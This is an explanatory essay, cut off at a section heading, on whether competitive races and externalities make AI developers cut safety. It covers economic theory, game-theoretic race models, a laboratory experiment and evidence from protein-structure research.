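# Whether race dynamics and externalities apply to a given AI technology

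## Races, externalities and the questions that decide whether they are present

A technology race is a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction, for which the developer neither pays nor is paid. Economists have long studied the two separately, races through patent contests and externalities through pollution. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) tend to combine them, arguing that AI developers hurry because their rivals do, cut back on safety to stay ahead, and leave other people to bear the harm. But whether there is a race and whether there are externalities are separate questions, and a technology may involve both, one or neither.

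The first claim is that competition makes developers trade safety for speed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, is one of several recent works that treat this pressure as a risk in its own right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers, describes how it works. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice. When every rival gives in to the pressure, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each lowers safety to gain speed and all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. A developer that would have built the same careless product with the market to itself is not in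 such a race, because competition did not make it less careful.

The second claim is that much of the harm falls on people who cannot charge for it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introductory article for the International Monetary Fund, gives the standard definition of externalities as the indirect effects of production and consumption on people who took no part in the transaction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets its users make sexual images of real people without their consent. The victim never bought anything from the developer, so she cannot take her business elsewhere.

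The presence of competitors or danger is not enough to show that race dynamics or externalities apply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, cautions that liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable product can all change how competition affects safety, so anyone who claims such an effect has to establish it for the setting in question.

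### Helmets and pucks

In 1960s ice hockey, the first claim held without the second. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, opens with a *Newsweek* report on a player who had been hit in the head with a stick. Players knew the danger, but many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One told the magazine that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", but would happily do so if the league required it of everyone. EconPort's teaching page *Why do hockey players support helmet rules* models this as a game between two teams. Playing without helmets keeps players cooler, helps them see and hear, and intimidates opponents, so it raises a team's odds of beating one that wears them. If both teams go without, the odds return to where they started and every player runs a greater risk of injury. The National Hockey League began to require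 helmets for new players in the 1979–80 season, and the last player without one retired after the 1996–97 season.

That is a race to the bottom in which players compete for an advantage on the ice instead of speed to market. The players who take the risk also suffer the injuries. Schelling would have called it an externality, because he used the word for any case in which one person's choice affects another, opponents included. It is not an externality in Helbling's narrower sense, which is the sense used in the second claim.

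An externality can exist without a race. Suppose an outdoor rink stands beside a road, with no competitor for miles. Pucks clear its low fence and crack the windscreens of passing cars. The owner saves the price of a higher fence, and the drivers pay for the glass.

The two cases need different remedies. Hockey players wanted one limit that bound every competitor, and restraint by a few of them would have achieved little. Schelling's harsher example is whaling, where whalers gain nothing by holding back, however many do so, if enough other ships hunt without limit. A pact between rink owners would do nothing for the drivers, who need a court, an insurer or a town council to make the owner pay.

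### Who makes a firm pay for an unsafe product

An owner who has to replace every broken windscreen will soon buy the fence. Economists say that he internalises the cost, meaning that he has to bear a cost he would otherwise leave to others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes three forces that normally make companies internalise the costs of unsafe products. Customers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy another, and the maker's reputation suffers. Liability law lets injured people sue. Regulation, by governments or by the industry itself, stops companies from selling unsafe goods or makes it expensive to do so.

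How effective each force is depends on who gets hurt. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Longer stopping distances endanger the people in the car, and car buyers care about that. They also endanger pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Customers can put far more pressure on the maker over harm to the car's occupants than over harm to others, which courts and regulators have to address.

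Drug companies gain a great deal by getting to market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because the same three forces, liability, regulation and the market, have together raised the "bottom" to a level that most people accept. They call this only the most plausible explanation. Trying to lead may be a poor strategy in such races, or something unidentified may make cutting safety unattractive, and either reason might also keep AI developers from racing to the bottom.

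For AI they expected all three forces to be weaker, for five reasons. First, buyers know too little to judge safety. Customers can't inspect a complex machine learning model, just as passengers can't inspect aviation software, and waiting for accidents to reveal the danger is a bad plan if an accident might be irreversible. Second, developers and regulators also know too little, since neural networks are hard to interpret and have too many possible inputs to test, so a company may underspend on safety in good faith. Third, much of the harm falls on third parties, such as defendants who suffer from biases in the software courts buy to predict reoffending. Some of that harm, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, is so diffuse that no single company is held responsible, and the damage from a disaster could exceed what any company or insurer can pay. Fourth, regulation is difficult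 to write because it requires technical understanding and AI companies can move abroad. Fifth, progress might come in a sudden leap, which would give one company a huge advantage before customers or courts had time to react.

Some of these reasons apply less now than they did in 2019. More regulation is aimed at AI than when Askell and colleagues wrote that little existed. Bengio and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law, both of which oblige developers to share information about risks in some cases, although most risk management remains voluntary. The shortage of information looks as serious as ever. Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves. They also leave open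 whether existing liability law suits AI, since a victim may have to work out whether the model developer, application builder, deployer or user was responsible. The sudden leap was speculative in 2019, as Askell and colleagues said. A milder version of the problem arises whenever progress is fast compared with the law, and Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation takes years.

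### How rivalry enters

A company that is sure to be first will spend on safety whatever customers, courts and regulators make worthwhile. Askell and colleagues then add competitors, assuming that money and staff used for safety could have gone to speed instead, and that each place in the finishing order is worth less than the one above it. If one company cuts its testing, it moves up the expected order and the others move down, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. If they all do, they finish in much the same order as if nobody had cut anything, but with riskier systems.

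Whether a company holds back depends on what it expects of the others. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival being careful. Careful development is worth *a* if the rival is careful too and *b* if the rival is not; cutting safety is worth *c* against a careful rival and *d* against a careless one. The company stays careful if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

An example with invented numbers shows how this connects the two claims. Let *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Care is then worth 3*p* and carelessness 3*p* + 1, so a company does better by cutting safety however much it trusts its rival, even though both would prefer 3 each to 1 each. Now suppose that courts or regulators take 2 from any company that cuts safety. Carelessness is then worth 3*p* − 1, so care is the better choice at every level of trust, without any negotiation. Forcing developers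 to pay for harm can therefore end a race as well as compensate the victims, provided that the payment is large enough and is actually collected.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a lot out. Care comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and a rival's conduct is often hard to observe. They also treat companies as if profit were their only motive, though they don't believe this. Competition isn't bad in general either. A price war is a collective problem for the companies in it but benefits their customers. Their largest reservation is that AI may not give first movers even a moderate advantage, and they describe the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios in which it does.

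### What being first is worth

A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain a developer gets from arriving before its rivals. The first seller in any market starts with all of it, so the gain counts only if it lasts after rivals enter. Marvin Lieberman, a management scholar who helped to popularise the term, lists four conditions in his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, at least one of which must hold for the lead to last: the pioneer can keep its technology to itself, it can seize scarce resources early, its customers would find it costly to switch, or its product becomes more useful as more people use it.

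Entering a market late also has advantages. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, listed four: a follower can free-ride on the pioneer's investment, wait until uncertainty about technology and demand has cleared, enter when the technology shifts, and exploit an established firm's slowness to adapt. Askell and colleagues add that a later entrant knows better what regulators will require.

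Evidence from ordinary markets shows little advantage for pioneers. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that earlier studies had overstated pioneers' success, because the usual databases left out firms that had failed and relied on survivors' descriptions of themselves as pioneers. They instead used published historical records for about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the true pioneers had failed, and the companies that led the market during its early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. The gap can be much shorter. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951, IBM followed in 1953, and IBM dominated the business by 1955.

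Other evidence appears to point the opposite way. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) cites a 1997 review in which 54 of 66 statistical tests supported a first-mover advantage. But the advantage vanished when the same reviewers excluded tests that used market share or had certain other doubtful design choices, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Market share is a poor measure of advantage because a firm can have a large share and make no money. Lieberman now says that first movers on balance do not do well, and that being first is better only in some circumstances.

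Speed of change is one such circumstance. Gomez and colleagues followed 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European markets from 1998 to 2008, a period that included the move from second- to third-generation networks. That move eroded the first entrants' market share and profits. Mobile networks are a fairly distant comparison for AI, but if the result carries over, rapid progress should make a lead less valuable. A sudden leap that rivals cannot copy would make a lead more valuable.

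However, developers act on what they believe the prize is, so a mistaken belief in a lasting lead can keep a race going. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the belief among governments that a lead in AI would last.

It also matters whether the race has an end. Much of the discussion of AI assumes a finish line, a decisive system that ends the contest. Askell and colleagues regard the case for one as speculative and describe an alternative, the perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead but none wins permanently. Companies in such a race still feel pressure to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small, but the pressure eases as a leader gets further ahead. Unlike a short race, a long one also gives rivals time to build trust and to retaliate against those who cheat. How long such a race can last may depend on the level of risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard,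 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

### Six questions to put to a technology

Questions 1 to 3 below concern the race, 4 and 5 the externality, and 6 bears on both.

1. Is being first worth much, and does the gain last? If so, a developer loses something real by waiting. If not, it can let a rival go ahead, learn from the rival's mistakes and take its time over safety.
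2. Does safety cost time or performance? A speed limit makes a self-driving car safer and slower, and where such costs are large a hurried developer has something to gain by cutting safety. Where reliability is what customers are paying for, hurry gives it no reason to.
3. Are rivals close, and are they really racing? Between close rivals a small saving on tests can change the order, while a leader with a wide margin can afford care. The one behind may be less relaxed: in the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged chose the unsafe option more often.
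4. Does harm fall on outsiders? If it does, customers have little reason to punish the developer for it. If it falls on buyers or on the developers themselves, the people at risk are also people with some power to demand safety.
5. Do customers, courts, insurers or regulators make the developer pay? A yes puts a floor under safety that competition cannot easily break. A no leaves the cost with whoever suffers the harm.
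6. Do capabilities move faster than testing and rule-making? If they do, evidence and penalties concern last year's product and arrive too late to shape this year's. If they do not, each failure can inform the next release.

The first claim holds only if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 are all yes. A clear no to any of them rules it out, however dangerous the technology may be. The second claim holds only if the answer to question 4 is yes and the answer to question 5 is no. Question 6 is the hardest to score because fast progress makes courts and regulators less effective, which makes both claims more likely, but also shortens how long any lead lasts, which makes the first claim less likely.

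## What formal models say must hold before competition lowers safety

In the worked example above, a company did better by cutting safety whatever its rival did. That result depended on the payoffs, and other payoffs make a different game. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) varied only the chance that the technology destroys everyone, and got a race at one end of the range, no race at the other, and a problem of trust in between.

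### Building or abstaining

Two players each own 10 units of value and must decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds gives up 1 unit. If anyone builds, a disaster wipes out both players' 10 units with probability *p*. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes the other's 10. The expected change for a player who builds alone is therefore −1 + 10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 9 − 20*p*. When both build, neither can take anything from the other, and the expected change for each is −1 − 10*p*. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 either to the rival or to the disaster.

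| Payoff to a player who | if the rival builds | if the rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| builds | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| abstains | −10 | 0 |

With no risk of disaster, this is the classic arms race. Building is better whatever the other player does, so both build, and each gets a payoff 1 lower than if neither had built. When disaster is certain, Grace calls the game a "suicide race", and neither player has a reason to enter it. When the chance of disaster is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other. If the other player abstains, building yields −1 and abstaining yields 0, but if the other player builds, building yields −6 and abstaining yields −10.

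With the same payoffs, building beats abstaining when *p* is below 0.45 if the other player abstains, and when *p* is below 0.9 if the other player builds. So both players build when *p* is below 0.45, and neither builds when it is above 0.9. In between, mutual building and mutual restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. Grace says the payoffs are made up (they treat human extinction as only ten times as bad as the cost of some research), so these thresholds are not estimates of real risk levels. But even with different payoffs, the more dangerous a technology is to the people building it, the less reason they have to race.

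But each player acts on its own estimate of *p*, so one optimist is enough to start the race. An optimist who puts the risk at 20 percent will build whatever anyone else does. A pessimist who puts it at 60 percent would have been happy for both to abstain, but once the optimist builds, the pessimist expects −7 from building and −10 from abstaining, and so builds too. Grace accepts that there may be little point in holding back against a rival who is mistaken and racing anyway. She would combine restraint with an attempt to talk to the other side.

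Going faster may be the wrong choice even against a rival committed to racing. Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and part of each player's safety work helps the other. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into capabilities, an unsafe system has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a player who gives up all safety work has an even chance of finishing first. That player still does better by working only on safety, because half of that work reaches the rival, and a rival winning with a half-safe system is a better result than either player winning with an unsafe one. The result depends heavily on how much of the safety work reaches the rival, and Grace has an imagined opponent point out that the rival may use none of it. She claims little for the model beyond showing that the answer is sensitive to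 such details.

### Enmity, small leads and what rivals know

In Grace's game, someone who abstains loses as much when the rival wins safely as when everyone dies. This is an extreme assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, treats the loss from a rival's safe win as a variable.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The chance that its system works equals its safety level; otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 minus their enmity, which measures how much they mind somebody else winning. Losing to a safe rival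 is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1, but when enmity is 0 no team minds who wins, so none has a reason to cut safety.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by 0.2. The team behind can still win if it sets its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. With enmity of 1, it will do so whenever it can, so the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.2 to win, and four races in five end in disaster. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.4, because the other team would rather lose to a moderately safe leader than win with an unsafe system. In general, the highest safety level the leader can keep and still win is its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. Safety is therefore lowest when the race is close and enmity is high, and a leader whose lead exceeds the enmity doesn't have to lower its safety at all.

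Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. In an example calculated here from the model's rules, two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose full safety and there are no disasters, because a small cut in safety would seldom change who wins. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to improve their odds of winning, and the chance of disaster is one in three. If all capabilities are public, the chance rises to about 42 percent, because teams with nearly equal capabilities push each other to almost no safety.

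That result depends on the assumption that the leading team always wins, however small its lead. This makes the race as decisive as possible, where decisiveness is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager varied decisiveness in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals who learn they are close cut safety, while those who learn they are far apart have less reason to take risks. The first effect is larger in a highly decisive race, as Armstrong and his co-authors found, but in a less decisive one, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge.

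In both of these models, a team gives up performance to be safer. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), it gives up time instead, by waiting to learn more about a risky technology before using it. A leader loses little by waiting if its rivals are years behind, but it loses a lot if one of them could finish during the wait.

### When firms can watch each other and respond

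The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. Firms that develop a technology over years can slow down, see whether a rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Instead of racing, firms can pace, which means developing more slowly than they could so that safety research can keep up.

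Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g* and their profits by (1 − *g*) × (α − β). If the hazard is lower than this gain in profit growth, racing is worth the danger and no agreement to pace can last. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*) × α, because its rival keeps gaining. If the hazard is higher than this larger figure, always racing makes no sense, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. If the hazard is between the two figures, either racing or pacing can sustain itself.

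With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half the firms' top speed, the dividing lines are hazards of 0.5 and 1. The hazard here is a kind of average, the constant level that would do the firms as much harm under endless racing as the rising danger they actually face. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of top speed, the lines would drop to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms would give up so little growth by pacing. So the answer to the sixth question, whether capabilities outrun testing, helps decide whether restraint can survive.

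Expectations matter most in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm slightly in the lead considers letting its rival catch up so that they can pace together. If the rival will pace once level, slowing down is the better choice. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing on is worth 0.3448, a difference of about 1.5 percent that is enough to rule out the slowdown. If safety research has already fallen too far behind, the leader would have to pause for so long that it prefers to keep racing, even under the strategy that otherwise leads to pacing.

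Here, as in Grace's game, more danger makes restraint easier, but only if the danger is to the firms themselves. The firms count only the profits a disaster would destroy, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also bore some of the losses to society. In this model, a technology that injures strangers but leaves its makers in business has a hazard of zero, so firms race however much harm it does. An externality can therefore create a race that would not exist if the same harm fell on the developers.

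Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose outsiders see a firm's newest system only after a lag. During the lag, the firm can race undetected while its rival paces. If safety research moves at half of top speed, a year of concealment gives the firm a lead of half a year's development at top speed, which the rival cannot undo once it finds out. Pacing therefore lasts in the middle range of hazard only if the lag is short enough. At high hazard it lasts whatever the lag, and at low hazard it fails even without one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the lag.

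Armstrong's teams are safer when they know less about each other, while these firms are safer when they can see each other. The two results are compatible because each team makes one irrevocable choice, whereas the firms can change course. A team can use news of a close rival only to cut safety, but a firm can also use it to reward the rival's restraint or respond to cheating.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

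In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model decisions that are hard to reverse, such as leaving a line of research. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees the other's decision at once, and both know that the other is rational, they stop by the point at which a firm would not go on even if its rival stood still. A firm that reaches this point knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too.

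If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the first firm to stop falls behind while the other continues unaware, and the danger persists. When the delay is long enough, neither firm finds it worthwhile to stop first, so racing forever can become self-enforcing. If the firms do race forever, disaster is certain. Better outcomes are also possible under the same conditions, but they are not guaranteed.

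In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival is not a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is very low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the likelihood falls further as trust grows.

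Faster detection of a rival's stop eventually makes stopping easier, but at moderate trust it can first make it harder. In one example, a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8 percent, and time is measured so that a continuing race lasts 1 unit on average before disaster. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, the two firms can agree to stop together. If it takes less, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. It becomes attractive to stop first only when the delay is below about 0.56 units, because the rival will then follow quickly. Partial improvements in monitoring may therefore be worse than none, at least for an agreement under which everyone stops at the same time.

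### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

Competition can slow firms down as well as speed them up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose products may be unsafe. Each firm chooses between releasing its product now and testing it for one more period. Once a product is on the market, everyone learns whether it is safe, and its maker can withdraw it before it does further harm. A firm that waits can run a beta test, a limited trial that gives an imperfect indication of whether the product is safe. A firm that releases alone in the first period keeps a larger share of the market afterwards. The risks are correlated because the two products rest on similar technology, so if one is unsafe, the other probably is too.

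The paper compares what the firms do with what would maximise their joint profit. This separates the effect of competition from the effect of firms paying for too little of the damage they cause, which can lead even a single firm to release too early. The paper assumes that an early release loses money in itself, so firms release early only to gain information or get ahead.

In the first case, beta tests are perfect, so firms learn nothing from an early release that they could not learn from a test. If the firms decided together, they would prefer to wait. When they decide separately, each may release early to take market share from the other, and if both do, neither gets ahead. This is a race to the bottom in the full sense, because the firms would have chosen more safety together. The temptation to release early grows with the first-mover advantage and with the correlation between the products.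 A head start helps a firm only when both products work, because if the rival's product fails, the firm will have the market to itself whenever it enters. Correlation makes it more likely that a firm with a working product faces a rival that also has one.

If tests are poor and the products are so alike that one firm's release reveals everything about the other's, the incentive reverses, and each firm wants the other to release its product and reveal the risks. Joint profit may be highest when both release, yet only one does, or neither. This is the late entrant's free ride described in the first section, where the follower now benefits from safety information produced by the other firm's release.

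In the general case, Choi and colleagues find that the type of distortion depends on how likely the products are to be unsafe. For a given first-mover advantage, firms release too early when this probability is low and wait too long when it is higher. When it is very high, both firms stay out of the market in the first period, as they would have agreed to do anyway. For some of the low probabilities, both firms waiting is also an equilibrium, and they rush only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

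The firms in this model can reverse a mistake, so they can learn from a rival's release, and an unsafe product can do only limited harm. In an existential catastrophe, the harm is not limited, and a firm that waited to learn from a rival's mistake gains nothing.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

None of these models estimates how much faster competitors go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, tries to estimate this for three companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the main scenario, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months.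 They would take 69 months under a common rule, which is a single limit that binds every competitor and is set here to maximise their joint payoff. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the rule.

Racing companies hurry for two reasons besides ordinary impatience. First, a company that arrives early is more likely to win the commercial prize. Second, each of the three companies considers only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the other two stand to lose as much as it does. Gan calls this the hazard externality. It is an externality in Schelling's broad sense, a harm that competitors impose on one another. The model does not include losses to anyone outside the companies.

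To compare the two, he asks how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, which is just the cost of waiting for future profit. For a racing company, it must be about 8.3 points, because the hazard externality adds 0.5 and the contest adds 7.5.

The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will chase the prize three times as hard. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first leaves only 39 percent of the gap attributable to the contest. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

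The attribution also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap instead of 91. A policy that only took the prize out of the race would therefore leave almost a third of the gap instead of less than a tenth. The contest's share, averaged over both orders of removal, falls from 65 to 44 percent, so the hazard externality then accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

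The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25 percent comes from another group's forecast about AI takeover this century, so none of these figures is a measurement. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the decisiveness of the contest to produce that share. The fitted value implies that a company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time. With half that decisiveness, the race would take 29 months and carry a 49 percent risk. The contest therefore matters in the main scenario largely because Gan assumes a fast race that impatience and the hazard externality cannot explain. He acknowledges this and describes the scenario as illustrative.

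The method also fails for some plausible inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no degree of decisiveness makes companies race at the assumed rate. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though unlike the 11.8 percent threshold, those estimates aren't conditional on companies going through the most dangerous period at full speed. The method also fails if that period is shorter than about 13 months.

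Gan's model is in tension with those of Fudenberg and Koh. Gan's companies race despite a 75 percent chance of losing everything, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* great danger made it untenable to race forever. Part of the explanation is that each of Gan's companies sets one research share for the whole period. A company that slows down cannot wait to see whether the others follow, and they cannot promise to. When one company cuts its research share to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the safety that the rule would bring. Companies that could respond month by month might do better, but perhaps not if they cannot see each other's work. In this model, both reasons for hurrying would disappear if all the companies published their findings at once.

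### Whether more rivals make the race worse

It sounds obvious that more competitors mean more pressure. In the models it depends on what a new competitor brings with it.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each new team's capability is drawn at random. Adding a team lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by taking risks. In the example above, with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, and from 42 to about 67 percent if all capabilities are public. The increase is much smaller in the second case because the risk is already high with two teams.

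*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's resources constant, so adding firms divides the same money and talent among more of them. Gan reports the paper's finding that this fragmentation shifts resources towards speed. Because the result assumes a fixed budget, it would describe a large company splitting in two better than the entry of a wealthy newcomer, which would add resources.

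In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power, and the effect of adding companies depends on what he assumes about danger. In the first version, the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many companies there are, so each is responsible for a smaller part of it and races harder as more join. With two companies, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research. With three, each puts in 50 percent, and with four, each reaches the ceiling of 95 percent. In the second version, each company adds a fixed amount of danger, so its share of responsibility for its own work no longer shrinks as others join. A prize of fixed size also matters less relative to everything else the growing industry stands to lose. The incentive to race peaks at three companies and then weakens, so each may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in every case he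 calculated, because there are more companies that could cause an accident.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a new entrant adds resources or divides existing ones, and whether it adds a separate source of danger. One could in principle check both for a given technology. A state-funded laboratory that trains its own model adds both resources and a separate source of danger, while a start-up that builds products on another company's model adds little of either.

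### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that firms calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, put people in a similar position. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or each player won 50 if they tied.

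A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that would make them lose everything they had earned in the game. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions made from the second round onwards.

The results supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 90 percent group did not play Unsafe less often than those in the 60 percent group, and a separate test of how much risk people liked to take did not predict their choices. The design may partly explain the first result. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and playing Unsafe in one of them put a player half a step ahead while adding only about 10 percentage points of risk, even in the most dangerous group.

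The state of the race did predict unsafe play. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607, with *p* = 0.002). Falling behind, the effect in the paper's title, was a weaker predictor. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of deficit multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.3. That estimate is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. Among players who had just played Unsafe themselves, the pattern disappeared or even reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these effects after seeing that their hypotheses had failed, and they call the findings exploratory. The evidence is stronger for the effect of the rival's last move,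 which fits the models in which a player's restraint depends on what it expects from the other side.

The experiment is less informative about whether competition lowers safety. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one, and Unsafe paid more in each round even without the prize. Some of those who chose it might have done the same alone. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the harm to outsiders that makes AI races a public concern. The game was short and played for small stakes, unlike the decisions of a company with a board, a regulator and a reputation. A version in which some participants played alone, and others had accidents that cost a bystander money, would test both claims much more directly.

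## Races measured from data: protein structures, drug discovery and high-speed trading

Structural biology has something close to the comparison group that the laboratory race lacked. Most scientists in the field compete to publish first, but a minority solve the same kind of problem with much less reason to care about being first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compares the two groups to estimate how competition affects the quality of scientific work.

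### Which proteins attract a race

Structural biologists work out how a protein's atoms are arranged. They usually grow crystals of the protein, expose them to X-rays and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. More time spent growing the crystals produces better ones, which give sharper data, and more time spent on the model leaves fewer errors in it.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lose a race are less likely to publish in top journals and receive 21 percent fewer citations. Coming first is therefore a substantial advantage, but the losers still get much of the credit.

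*Race to the Bottom* begins with a model in which each scientist decides when to stop improving a project and publish it. She stops sooner if the reward for publishing first is much larger than for publishing second, if rivals tend to start at about the same time, or if she thinks a rival probably exists. Important problems attract more people, so the model predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important structures.

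Hill and Stein tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals have required authors to deposit their structures since the late 1990s. To measure importance using only what a scientist could have known at the start, they predicted how often other papers would cite each structure from facts such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. This prediction, which they call the structure's potential, is a rough guide because it captures only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank.

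The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. Hill and Stein combined three technical scores, which measure how sharp the data are and how well the model fits, into one index. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so authors cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein counted a structure as part of a race if a second team had deposited a near-identical one before the archive released the first.

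Structures near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) had about a 10 percent chance of a race, compared with 6 percent for those near the bottom (the 10th). Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, or 11 percent of the typical 1.8 years. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which would move a structure from the middle of the field to about the bottom quarter if the scores followed a bell curve.

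### Hurry or difficulty

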